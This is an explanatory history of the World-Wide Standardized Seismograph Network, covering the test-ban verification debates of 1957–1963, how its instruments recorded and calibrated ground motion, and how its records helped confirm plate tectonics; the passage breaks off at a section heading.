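# The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network: what test-detection money did for earth science, and what AI verification could learn from it

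## Why did a nuclear test ban need better seismology?

In 1961, the United States began installing the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), a network of about 120 identical earthquake-recording stations around the world. The US Defense Department paid for it because a nuclear test ban needed a way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The records also greatly benefited earth scientists, and the US National Academies credit them with feeding the most widely used seismological research network in the world. Some people infer that this civilian success kept test-detection experts employed, and that research on verifying AI agreements could win lasting support in the same way.

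Demand for the network grew out of a debate, most intense between 1957 and 1960, over whether anyone could police a test ban.

### Waves, magnitude and the first motion

A seismograph measures how the ground moves at one place. A weight hangs inside it on a spring or pivot. When the ground shakes, the frame moves with it, the weight lags behind, and the instrument records the difference between their movements over time. An earthquake or buried explosion thousands of kilometres away appears on the trace as a series of wiggles, because it sends out several kinds of wave that travel at different speeds.

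Body waves travel through the Earth's interior. The fastest of them, the P-wave, squeezes and stretches rock much as sound does air. Seismologists can work out where a P-wave started from its arrival times at several stations. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth. They are slower, and each cycle of shaking lasts ten seconds or more, compared with about one second for a distant P-wave. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that almost all the early discussion of test bans dealt with P-waves alone.

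Seismologists calculate an event's magnitude, or size, from the height of its waves on the trace, corrected for distance. Each whole unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives a magnitude of about 3.8 to 4.5, depending on the place, for a one-kiloton explosion (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) in solid contact with the surrounding rock. About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 or more.

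Detecting a seismic event means noticing that it happened, while identifying it means telling whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to identify an event, which was by the direction of the first P-wave motion. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first motion should be upward at every distant station. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes the rock in some directions and pulls it in others, so the first motion should be downward at at least some stations.

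The rule is sound in principle, but it depends on the first swing of the trace, which is often much smaller than what follows. Background noise can hide that swing even when a station records the rest of the event well. A clear downward motion shows that the event was an earthquake, but upward motion at every station doesn't prove it was an explosion, because there may have been no station where the ground dropped. The United States already had this problem of identification with the listening stations it kept around the Soviet Union. A technical paper that reached the National Security Council in 1958 with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* put the chance of detecting an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more at 90 to 100 per cent, but gave no way to identify one.

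### Rainier and the Geneva plan

Fallout had made testing a public issue. In 1954 the 15-megaton American test Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. By 1957 the Americans and the Soviets were both willing to discuss a ban, but the Americans wanted a control system in place before signing and the Soviets wanted the ban first.

On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, under the Nevada Test Site. It was the first nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products underground. The testers wanted to avoid delays like those of 1956, when they had waited up to three weeks at a time for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. But a contained explosion leaves no debris in the air for aircraft to collect, so distant observers can detect it only by its seismic waves.

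The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had detected the Rainier explosion. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales found many other wiggles of about the same size in that record within the same 24 hours, so nobody would have picked out the explosion without already knowing when it happened.

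President Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle what was feasible before diplomats began negotiating. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but later agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegates from eight countries. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were far harder, and the delegates had only one such explosion to reason from.

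The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts worldwide. Two young American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton, if five stations had to record a clear first motion each time. The delegates closed the gap mostly by setting a less demanding goal. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published by the CIA, describes how the Western side suggested designing for five kilotons, which reduced its own requirement to 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each post would have about ten seismometers and perhaps 30 specialists. Seismology largely determined the number of posts, although every post would also monitor other signals.

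Even if the plan worked as designed, the experts expected to identify only 90 per cent of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The rest, between 20 and 100 events a year, would look suspicious, and someone would have to inspect the sites. Every weakness in the seismology therefore meant more demands for inspections, which the Soviet Union did not want because it regarded foreign inspectors as spies.

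### Hardtack II and the big hole

The plan lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States carried out a test series called Hardtack II. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), counts seven underground explosions in the series, while Richards and Zavales count eight. The peak seismic signals were about 60 per cent as high as Rainier had led people to expect, and beyond 2,000 kilometres the first motion was weaker still in proportion. In papers attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from 30 December 1958, American seismologists concluded that the Geneva claims about five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". James Fisk, who had chaired the American delegation in Geneva, told the meeting that the explosions were nearly as easy to detect as before,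 but they were harder to identify.

Small changes in magnitude mattered because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop. American seismologists now rated Rainier at about 4.1, down from their earlier figure of 4.25. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, use this revision to show how much policymakers had to know to follow the debate. They had to know both how many more earthquakes occur at the lower magnitude and that such measurements had a margin of error of 0.4 either way. The revision was well within that margin, but Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, compared with the Geneva experts' estimate of 20 to 100.

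Soviet scientists disputed nearly all of this when the two sides met again in November and December 1959. They objected to the American seismographs and wanted to leave out readings taken between roughly 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. With those readings included, a one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65; the Soviet calculation gave 4.2. The American side then estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet side estimated 3,000. A difference of half a magnitude unit changes the count by only a factor of three or four, so the two delegations presumably also disagreed about how many earthquakes occur at a given magnitude. Barth found that the scientists divided along national lines on practically every open question. There was data from too few explosions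 to settle the dispute.

The American estimate proved far too pessimistic. Romney had said that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could be confused with nuclear tests. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero, though seismologists only established this by the early 1970s.

A second setback came from theoretical work on how a country might muffle an explosion. Albert Latter and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, did this work at the suggestion of the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outward, which produces much of the distant signal. If the bomb instead hangs in a very large cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could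 shrink the signal by a factor of as much as 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

The difficulty is making a large enough cavity. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (Berkner, 1959) gave the White House a scientific panel's detailed review of the idea. The panel estimated that a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity 33 metres in radius if the rock could stand a pressure of 50 atmospheres. A cavity for about seven kilotons, dissolved out of a salt dome with water, would take six months to a year to make and cost $4 million to $7 million. The panel's theory predicted that a cavity would reduce the signal by a factor of 700 at long range. But it also predicted a ground shock some 30 times weaker than that measured from explosions in the open air, and the panel could not explain why. Its members were prepared to say that a tester could cut the signal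 "by a factor of ten or more", and that only experiments would show how much more. Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, joined Latter in presenting the theory at Geneva, which made it hard to dismiss as a manoeuvre by the ban's opponents. The Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss it.

### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

The panel behind that memorandum had a wider task. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had set it up around the turn of the year under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, and asked it how to repair the Geneva system without adding manned posts. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) observed that the system relied mainly on a single phenomenon, the direction of the first P-wave motion. The members picked out four improvements already within reach:

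- Long-period surface waves could identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, on what the panel called a conservative estimate.
- Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could bring the limit for identification down towards one kiloton.
- A hundred seismometers at each post, in place of ten, would make signals stand out from the noise 1.5 to 2.5 times as well.
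- Seismometers several thousand feet down a borehole might improve the detection of small signals about tenfold.

The panel also made two broader points that mattered more for the network. It said that seismology had never had the support many other sciences enjoyed, and that vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could yet predict. It also said that the United States should, within a year, supply the world's existing seismic stations with the new instruments the Geneva experts had recommended, even if it had to act alone.

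At the end of the Second World War, most of the world's observatories still had no properly calibrated instruments, and reliable timing came only with the crystal clocks of the post-war years. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes the field before 1959 as "relatively primitive", the work of a handful of dedicated people with few resources.

In its full recommendations of March 1959, the panel asked for modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations. It proposed spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years on chemical and nuclear test explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, national support for pure seismology in the United States had until then been about $0.7 million a year. They write that the government appropriated and spent money at the proposed level for seismology, but not for the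 nuclear explosions.

The proposed $18 million is about 26 times the baseline of $0.7 million. In a later article, from 2003, Barth put the increase at more than thirtyfold, which from the same base would mean over $21 million a year. The most likely reason for the difference is that the first ratio compares a proposal with a baseline, while Barth was describing actual funding growth. The first ratio also depends on which items are counted, and adding the $12 million for explosions would raise it to 43. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives total spending on seismology before 1970 as $202 million, or just under $20 million a year, some 28 times the old level. Because this is an average, funding in some years could have been more than thirty times the old level. The total also includes the cost of building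 and running stations, so the money available to university researchers rose by less than any of these ratios suggests.

The panel wanted the research centrally directed and funded as one package, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). On 23 April the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accepted the job, according to a White House progress report archived by the advocacy group ICAAD. On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department started the programme and made money available to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The whole effort was named Vela and later included satellites to watch for tests in space. Vela Uniform covered underground explosions. Its managers set out to detect smaller events, identify them reliably, and locate them precisely enough for inspectors to know where to look. The new seismograph network was one of Vela Uniform's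 projects.

### What the 1963 treaty left open

Research and negotiation now proceeded at the same time. In February 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons, with around 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold the next month but refused the inspection quota. The talks broke down in January 1962, after both countries had resumed testing.

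Vela's results soon led the United States to soften its position. Better data cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes from 100 to about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 above magnitude 4. By early 1963 Washington was asking for 8 to 10 inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering 2 or 3. The Americans thought they might manage with seven sealed automatic recording stations in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets would accept only three. The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections. Better seismology alone probably would not have secured a comprehensive ban, since Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the treaty even if Moscow had accepted it.

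The three governments settled for a partial ban. In the text published by Britain's FCDO (1964), Article I of the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It prohibits explosions in "any other environment" only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August 1963 and it took effect on 10 October. It had no provisions for verification (checking whether parties comply), and each side relied on what it could observe from outside the other's territory.

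A contained underground test therefore remained legal. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on an extensive programme of American underground testing and on better monitoring of other countries, and President Kennedy agreed to both. Besides catching violations, seismology could help American officials learn something about Soviet weapons from the size and timing of Soviet underground explosions. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

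## How did the network record earthquakes and share the records?

The network that grew out of the Berkner panel's proposal had the same equipment at every station, so a seismologist could read a paper record from Bolivia the same way as one from Finland.

A special committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, guided the design. According to *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* (National Academies Press), the committee wanted reliable instruments of a proven type that would cover a broad range of wave periods and need no long development. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a Commerce Department agency with years of experience running earthquake observatories, installed and managed the stations. The US Geological Survey (USGS) took over that job in the early 1970s.

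### From the ground to the paper

On 9 February 1971 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck San Fernando, California. The network had a station at Kevo in northern Finland, about 8,100 kilometres away. The first P-waves reached it in eleven to twelve minutes, and the surface waves took half an hour or more.

Like every station in the network, Kevo had six seismometers. Three responded best to quick shaking and three to slow shaking. In each set, one measured vertical movement and the other two measured horizontal movement in perpendicular directions.

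Movement between a seismometer's weight and its frame generated a small electric current, which turned a tiny mirror in a galvanometer. The mirror reflected a beam of light onto photographic paper wrapped around a slowly turning drum. Because the beam had no weight or friction, even a very slight turn of the mirror could produce a visible wiggle.

The committee split the range between two sets of seismometers, one for periods shorter than those of the strongest background noise and one for longer periods. Ocean waves constantly shake the ground, most strongly at periods of about 3 to 9 seconds, and seismologists call this shaking microseisms. A distant P-wave has a period of about one second and may be much smaller than the microseisms. If a single instrument magnified everything enough to show the P-wave, the microseisms would cover the sheet.

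The split depends on each instrument's free period, the time its moving part takes to swing back and forth once if undisturbed. A seismometer with a free period of one second responds well to shaking that repeats about once a second or faster, but slower shaking carries its weight along with the frame and produces little current. A galvanometer with a free period of 100 seconds responds too slowly to follow quick changes in current, so it weakens the faster waves. As a result, both sets recorded waves in the gap between the bands only faintly.

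| | Short-period set | Long-period set |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometer's free period | 1 second | 15 or 30 seconds |
| Galvanometer's free period | 0.75 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Speed of the paper | 60 mm a minute | 15 or 30 mm a minute |
| Magnification | 3,125 to 400,000 | 750 to 6,000 |

Each sheet measured 29 by 91 centimetres, according to Glover's *Catalog of Seismogram Archives*, the American data centre's 1983 list of its holdings. At 60 millimetres a minute, the drum took about 15 minutes to turn once, so a day's recording filled about 96 lines, no more than three millimetres apart. A strong earthquake would have sent the trace across many neighbouring lines. The slower long-period drums recorded only 24 or 48 lines a day.

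One millimetre along a short-period trace represented one second. The timing had to be accurate because P-waves deep in the Earth travel eight kilometres or more in a second, so a clock that is one second wrong can put the earthquake several kilometres out of place. Each station had a crystal clock that controlled both the speed of the drum and the time marks on the paper. It was accurate to one part in ten million, or about a hundredth of a second a day. Every 12 hours the equipment also stamped a radio time signal onto the records so that a reader could check the clock. Batteries could run the whole system for eight hours if the power failed.

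The long-period seismometers were sensitive enough to pick up disturbances other than ground motion. The USGS (2014) guide for users of the records illustrates several kinds of false signal, probably caused by air pressure changes in the instrument vault, temperature changes that bent a spring or hinge, and convection currents.

### Turning a trace into ground movement

To find out how far the ground moved, a seismologist divides the height of the trace by the magnification. The USGS guide gives an example magnification of 50,000 for a short-period instrument at a wave period of one second. If a P-wave with that period makes a wiggle 5 millimetres high, the ground moved 5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0001 millimetres. The guide's example for the long-period instruments is 1,500. At that magnification, a surface wave that makes a wiggle 15 millimetres high, three times as tall as the P-wave's, means the ground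 moved 0.01 millimetres, a hundred times as far.

Now suppose an observatory using its own old instrument records the same P-wave as a wiggle 10 millimetres high. Its staff know only that the magnification is between 25,000 and 100,000. The ground there may have moved anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.0004 millimetres, so nobody can tell whether the wave was stronger than at the first station or just as strong. This fourfold uncertainty equals 0.6 magnitude units. A slightly smaller gap, between the American and Soviet figures for a one-kiloton explosion, had divided the scientists at Geneva.

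Knowing an instrument's magnification at one period would not have solved the problem, because an instrument magnifies some periods more than others. Two instruments with different response curves record the same ground movement as differently shaped traces. The small first swing, which the Geneva experts had relied on, might show clearly on one and barely at all on the other.

Seismologists could work out the response of an existing instrument, but they had to do it station by station. The Vela Uniform programme also paid for some of this work. Miller reported the results for one such group of stations in *Calibration of long-period seismographs at thirteen stations throughout the world*.

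The network's designers built a calibration check into every record. At the beginning and end of each sheet, the equipment sent a known electric current through the seismometer to push its weight with a known force. The height of the resulting pulse on the paper gave the magnification, and the way it rose and died away gave the response at other periods. USGS's *Long-period vertical seismogram on paper* reproduces the Kevo sheet from the day of the San Fernando earthquake, with both pulses visible. A difference between them would have shown that the instrument had changed during the day.

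Operators could still adjust their instruments to suit the site. A switch changed the magnification in steps, each double the last, and hardly affected the shape of the response curve. A station on a noisy island could therefore run at a much lower magnification than one on quiet rock inland, and their records would remain comparable. According to National Academies Press, earlier networks had never widely achieved this degree of calibration.

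The instruments were not perfectly identical in practice. For the long-period sets, the USGS guide gives both the design response curves and "typical" curves derived by averaging about 30 measured pulses. Anyone who wanted numbers for a computer had to trace the wiggles on the paper records by hand, which was slow and not very accurate. A sheet also could not show both very weak and very strong shaking well.

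### From the station to the researcher

Before the network existed, earthquake records rarely left the institution that owned them. A researcher who wanted to see how one earthquake looked around the world had to ask many observatories for their records and then interpret records made by many kinds of instruments.

The network's organisers set up a copying centre while installing the stations. Staff at each station developed the photographic sheets and sent them to the centre, which was first in Washington, then in Asheville, North Carolina, and finally in Boulder, Colorado. The sheets were so large and oddly shaped that the centre needed a special microfilming system. High-resolution cameras copied them onto 70 and 35-millimetre film until mid-1978, and onto microfiche after that. A stamp in the bottom left corner of the Kevo copy identifies the record.

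Six sheets a day from each of 120 stations come to about 260,000 a year. By 1983, when the centre was also copying records from other networks, Glover put the intake at more than 300,000 a year and the whole archive at more than 5 million.

Anyone could buy copies for a nominal price, whether or not they were American or worked for the Defense Department. According to the 1983 catalogue, buyers had to pay in advance, but seismologists from the United States or abroad could arrange a visit and use the film files for free. A graduate student studying an earthquake in Peru could order the records from a hundred stations at once, and each copy included the pulses needed to convert its trace into ground movement.

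The films still exist, though the network lost its last support in 1996. Staff at the USGS laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, have been scanning the films of earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above, and researchers can find the scans through Legacy Seismic Data, a website on old earthquake records.

### Where the stations went

The call for proposals to build the equipment went out in November 1960, and a manufacturer had the contract early the next year. The first installation is usually dated to October 1961, at the Albuquerque laboratory. Glover's table gives 3 October for Albuquerque but September dates for stations in Missouri, New Jersey and Texas, so the order of the first few is uncertain. About 90 stations were running by the end of 1963, and 117 by the end of 1967, when the network was essentially complete.

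Published station totals range from 117 to 125, mainly because the network kept changing. The figure of 117 is for the end of 1967. Another source counts 121 stations eventually installed, while National Academies Press gives 123 as the original number. Glover's table has 130 entries, of which 23 have closing dates, leaving the 107 stations that were running in 1983. Some of the 130 were late additions, such as Brasília in 1973. Mashhad in Iran appears twice, with different codes and opening dates (1965 and 1976). The total therefore depends on the year and on whether a station that closed and reopened nearby counts once or twice.

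The organisers put most stations at institutions that had a lasting interest in seismology or looked likely to develop a research programme. They chose a few other sites because the location was especially useful or the ground had little background vibration. Most stations were outside the United States, including one at the South Pole.

Each host institution was given the instruments, a contact printer for duplicating seismograms, and training. A technician visited once a year to do the repairs and calibration that local staff could not. In return, the host provided a site and people to tend the equipment, and the foreign hosts together paid a substantial part of the cost. Small observatories got modern equipment they might never have been able to afford, while the United States received daily records from places where it had no observatory of its own.

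Several countries stayed out, for different reasons:

- The Soviet Union and its allies received invitations but did not take part.
- China and France were developing nuclear weapons and wanted to keep the option of testing them.
- The French-speaking countries of Africa also stayed out, presumably because of their ties to France.
- Canada already had a standardised network of its own.

These gaps were partial. Glover's table includes a station at Lormes in France, which opened in March 1966, and one at Copper Mine in northern Canada, which opened in April 1963 and also appears in the list of Canadian stations. Researchers lost little by Canada's absence, because its 28 standard stations each produced six records a day, much like the American ones, and the American data centre sold film copies of these records going back to 1962. China began a routine exchange in late 1980, when the centre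 installed one of its cameras at the State Seismological Bureau. Researchers could then order records from 17 Chinese stations.

### What the hosts knew

The United States presented the network to its hosts as an advance in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. A newsletter sent around the world promoted the network's benefits, and every issue included a map of the stations. The blank space across the Soviet Union suggested that Moscow had chosen not to contribute to science.

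The network's purpose was not disclosed, but it was not kept secret either. The Geneva talks had made test detection a public subject, and American scientists named their military sponsors in published work. The notes to Miller's calibration report, for example, list ARPA, Vela Uniform and an Air Force laboratory. A seismologist who followed the field could have guessed why the Americans were giving away expensive instruments. It is harder to know what officials in the host governments understood.

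Denmark ran the stations in Greenland, which has few earthquakes and was therefore a good place to detect explosions elsewhere. Aarhus University's *Detecting earthquakes or bombs*, an outline of a historical research project, describes how American agencies drew the Danish Geodetic Institute's small Seismic Section into joint research, partly to gain access to knowledge and sites in Greenland that would otherwise have been hard to get. The Danes at first accepted this because it gave them a way into the growing American research community. In 1961, when Denmark was forming its own policy on nuclear arms control, they began to question the political motives behind the support.

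The Danish seismologists joined the network despite their doubts. According to Glover's table, a station opened in Copenhagen in January 1962, and four more opened in Greenland between November 1962 and October 1963. According to Aarhus University, the relationship became more politically charged, and each side followed its own agenda. The Danish seismologists seem to have decided that the instruments were worth having whatever the Americans wanted from them. But Denmark was only one host, and an unusually well-connected one. Inge Lehmann, who had led its seismological work for 25 years, had been visiting American laboratories since 1952. Seismologists in countries with fewer such contacts may have known much less.

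### The Soviet network

The Soviet Union built its own network, the Unified System of Seismic Stations. Its 168 stations outnumbered those in the American network, but they covered only one country, so they could not record a distant earthquake from all sides as stations on every continent could.

The Soviet stations used a seismograph named after its designer, Kirnos. It magnified ground movement about equally over periods from a fraction of a second to ten seconds or more. It therefore recorded the waves from a strong earthquake accurately, but it also picked up the microseisms that the American committee had worked to avoid. Operators had to keep the magnification low because of them, commonly at around a thousand. At that setting, the P-wave in the earlier example would have made a mark a tenth of a millimetre high instead of five millimetres. Soviet observatories needed separate short-period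 instruments to detect weak or distant events.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to learn what the other's equipment could do. In 1961 E. Savarensky, of the Institute of the Physics of the Earth in Moscow, proposed to Maurice Ewing of Columbia University that their institutions swap seismographs on a purely scientific basis. An equal exchange would give Soviet scientists access to American technology without the obligations of accepting a gift. When Ewing asked for permission, American political and military officials agreed because they expected the United States to gain more than the Soviet Union. The two institutions stayed in contact for the next four years and arranged visits by scientists. Danish seismologists, backed by their foreign ministry, offered to run a station that would connect the two networks.

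These efforts would hardly have been necessary if Soviet records had been as easy to buy as American ones. Soviet seismologists had access to the open American archive, but the archive's 1983 catalogue lists no Soviet network, though it includes the Canadian and Chinese ones. The centre also sold packages of records that stations in many countries contributed under an international exchange. Soviet stations may have taken part, but the exchange covered only earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 and a few other events of unusual interest, and no underground nuclear test has ever reached that magnitude.

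## What did the records contribute to plate tectonics?

Plate tectonics is the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of a few large, rigid plates that move a few centimetres a year. The plates are about 100 kilometres thick and lie on weaker rock that can flow slowly. At mid-ocean ridges, plates move apart and molten rock rises between them to form new sea floor. At deep-sea trenches, one plate bends down and sinks beneath another. Elsewhere, plates slide past each other along faults such as the San Andreas in California.

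In 1963 nobody had yet put together the theory of plate tectonics, and most geologists rejected its ancestor, continental drift. Alfred Wegener had argued earlier in the century that the continents were once joined, but he could not convincingly explain how they pushed through the solid ocean floor. In 1961 and 1962 the American geologists Robert Dietz and Harry Hess addressed this problem by proposing that the sea floor itself spreads outwards from the mid-ocean ridges. Hess added that old floor sinks back into the Earth at the trenches. Some scientists accepted that new floor was forming but thought the whole Earth was expanding to make room for it.

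Earthquakes bear on this dispute because seismologists can work out from them where rock is breaking and which way it is moving.

### Where the earthquakes were

Seismologists had known since the 1920s that earthquakes cluster in certain zones, and the French seismologist J. P. Rothé published a world map of the zones in 1954. LibreTexts' *Developing the Theory*, which reprints the map, says the network's data made it possible to map the zones precisely. According to National Academies Press, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of those locations both increased by a factor of three to five during the 1960s.

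Muawia Barazangi and James Dorman plotted about 29,000 epicentres, the points on the surface directly above earthquakes, for the years 1961 to 1967. Their map appears in *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics* (1968), in which Isacks, Oliver and Sykes, three seismologists at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, brought the seismic evidence together. Most of the epicentres fall in narrow, continuous belts around large areas with hardly any earthquakes. The belts are thinnest along the mid-ocean ridges, where some are less than 20 kilometres wide, whereas in California the smaller earthquakes scatter across more than 200 kilometres.

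Rigid plates would produce a map like this, since they would grind against each other at their edges and barely deform inside. But the map was weaker evidence than it looks, because Le Pichon and others had drawn the plates partly by following the earthquake belts. Some of the agreement was therefore guaranteed, as Isacks and his co-authors acknowledged. The idea of rigid plates was also older than the map. Wessel and Muller (2015), in *Plate Tectonics*, credit the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson with arguing in 1965 that continuous belts of earthquakes divide the surface into rigid plates. The 29,000 epicentres date from 1961 onward, and the network barely existed that year, so other stations must have supplied some of the readings.

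### Which way the rock slipped

A focal mechanism is the orientation of a fault and the direction of its slip. Seismologists work it out from the same first P-wave motions that the Geneva experts had hoped would identify explosions.

Suppose the rock north of a vertical east-west fault jerks east while the rock south of it jerks west. The northern block pushes on the rock to the north-east and pulls away from the rock to the north-west. The southern block pushes on the rock to the south-west and pulls away from the rock to the south-east. Stations to the north-east and south-west therefore record an upward first motion, and stations to the north-west and south-east record a downward one. If the fault had slipped the other way, each station would have recorded the opposite first motion.

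For distant stations there is an extra step, because their waves leave the earthquake heading down into the Earth and curve back to the surface. The seismologist imagines a small sphere around the earthquake and marks the point where the wave to each station passed through its lower half. To draw this on flat paper, the seismologist uses a circle of radius 1. Each station goes in its compass direction from the centre, at a distance of

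R = √2 × sin(i/2)

where i is the angle between the departing wave and straight down. A wave that leaves straight down falls at the centre, one that leaves at 30 degrees falls 0.37 of the way out, and one that leaves horizontally falls on the rim. A solid dot marks an upward first motion and an open dot a downward one. The task is then to find two planes, at right angles to each other, that separate the solid dots from the open ones.

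One of those planes is the fault, but the seismologist cannot tell which from the dots alone, because slip along the other plane would produce the same pattern. In the example, a north–south fault whose east side jerked north would give identical readings. To identify the fault, the seismologist needs other evidence, such as the line of a known fault on the sea floor.

The pattern also reveals the type of fault:

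- Where blocks slide past each other horizontally, solid and open dots fill alternate quarters of the circle. Geologists call this strike-slip faulting.
- Where the crust is stretching and one block drops, the distant stations record downward motion. This is normal faulting.
- Where the crust is shortening and one block rides up over another, the distant stations record upward motion. This is thrust faulting, and it can look much like an explosion.

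Determining an earthquake's focal mechanism from first motions requires stations in all directions and accurate readings. Before the network, 15 to 20 per cent of first motions often fell on the wrong side of the planes seismologists had drawn. Researchers had published more than a thousand focal mechanisms by the mid-1960s, but only about thirty came from the mid-ocean ridges and their extensions on land and in the Arctic. A 1964 review found that almost all of those thirty were ambiguous.

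### The test at the offset ridges

Long scars called fracture zones cut across the crest of a mid-ocean ridge, and at each one the crest stops and starts again some distance to the side. In the Atlantic near the equator, the fracture zones run roughly east to west, and each piece of crest lies further east than the piece to its north.

The natural explanation was that faults had torn apart a ridge that was once straight. To produce the steps near the equator, the rock north of each fault would have had to move west relative to the rock south of it. If the faults were still active, the north side should slip west during earthquakes, which should occur along the whole length of the fracture zone.

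Wilson (1965), in *A New Class of Faults and their Bearing on Continental Drift*, proposed that the pieces of crest had formed in their present positions and had not moved apart since, and that the sea floor was spreading away from each of them. Between the two crests, the floor north of the fracture zone lies east of its crest and so moves east, while the floor to the south lies west of its crest and moves west. This slip is the reverse of what a torn ridge would produce. Beyond the crests, the floor on both sides of the fracture zone moves in the same direction, so few earthquakes should occur there. Wilson called this a transform fault because it is a junction where one feature "changes into another", in a definition quoted by the European Geosciences Union (EGU).

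Lynn Sykes had already found evidence for half of this prediction. In a 1963 paper that Wilson cited, he located earthquakes in the South Pacific and found that those on fracture zones happened almost entirely between the ridge crests. The direction of slip was still unknown, and the two explanations implied opposite directions.

Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, worked out the focal mechanisms of 17 earthquakes that occurred between March 1962 and March 1966. He used long-period records from more than 125 stations of the network, about 25 Canadian stations and about 20 that worked with Lamont. Ten of the earthquakes were on fracture zones, seven in the Atlantic and three in the Pacific. All ten were mainly strike-slip, with slip in the direction Wilson had predicted.

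Sykes still had to choose between two possible fault planes for each earthquake. The evidence favoured the plane that nearly always lined up with the fracture zone. In the Romanche trench near the equator, for example, that plane ran 87 degrees from north and the trench about 80 degrees. The epicentres also lay in rows along the fracture zones, and rocks dredged from there showed signs of intense shearing. The other plane would have meant sideways slip almost parallel to the ridge, but two earthquakes on the crest, away from any known fracture zone, showed the crust stretching across the ridge.

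Some of the ten results were weaker than others. The earthquake on the Eltanin fracture zone in the South Pacific was too small and remote to give a unique answer, so Sykes assumed that the slip ran along the fracture zone and used the records only to find its direction. Wilson's theory also predicts that the slip reverses where the ridge crest steps the other way, and testing this guards against a mistake that flips every reading. Only two of the ten earthquakes tested the reversal, and one of them was the Eltanin earthquake, so the evidence for it came mostly from a single Atlantic earthquake on 17 May 1964.

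By 1968 Sykes and others had more than fifty focal mechanisms from the worldwide ridge system, and they showed the same pattern. Some came from the Gulf of California, where transform faults connect short pieces of ridge. Sliding the Baja California peninsula back along those faults would fit it into a notch in the coast of mainland Mexico.

### Why the readings improved

Fewer than 1 per cent of Sykes's readings fell on the wrong side of the planes, down from about 20 per cent before the network's data became available, according to National Academies Press. The network was a large part of the cause, though not all of it. More sensitive instruments let Sykes use earthquakes of about magnitude 6, whereas an earthquake of magnitude 7 strikes the ridges only once every few years. The long-period records also often made the first motion clearer. When an earthquake on the Easter fracture zone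 reached Arequipa in Peru on 7 March 1963, the first motion was uncertain on the short-period trace but plainly upward on the long-period one.

But other researchers using the network got less consistent results. William Stauder and Gilbert Bollinger of Saint Louis University had already studied seven of the same earthquakes, with records from the network and other stations. Between 5 and 30 per cent of their P-wave readings were inconsistent. Sykes read every seismogram himself and relied on long-period records wherever he could. He also found that readings from four stations repeatedly conflicted with those from nearby stations. The network's data centre confirmed that three of the four were recording upward motion as downward, and technicians corrected the fault on maintenance visits.

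The cleaner readings did not change the answers much. Except for one earthquake, where a small foreshock had confused the analysis, Stauder and Bollinger's planes agreed with Sykes's to within about 15 degrees. According to Sykes, Stauder and Bollinger had missed that their strike-slip earthquakes lay on fracture zones and that one plane ran along the zone in each case. Their sample also contained no mirror-image case. Good records from the network were not enough to make the discovery. Someone also had to study them with Wilson's question in mind and choose earthquakes that could answer it.

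### Plates that sink

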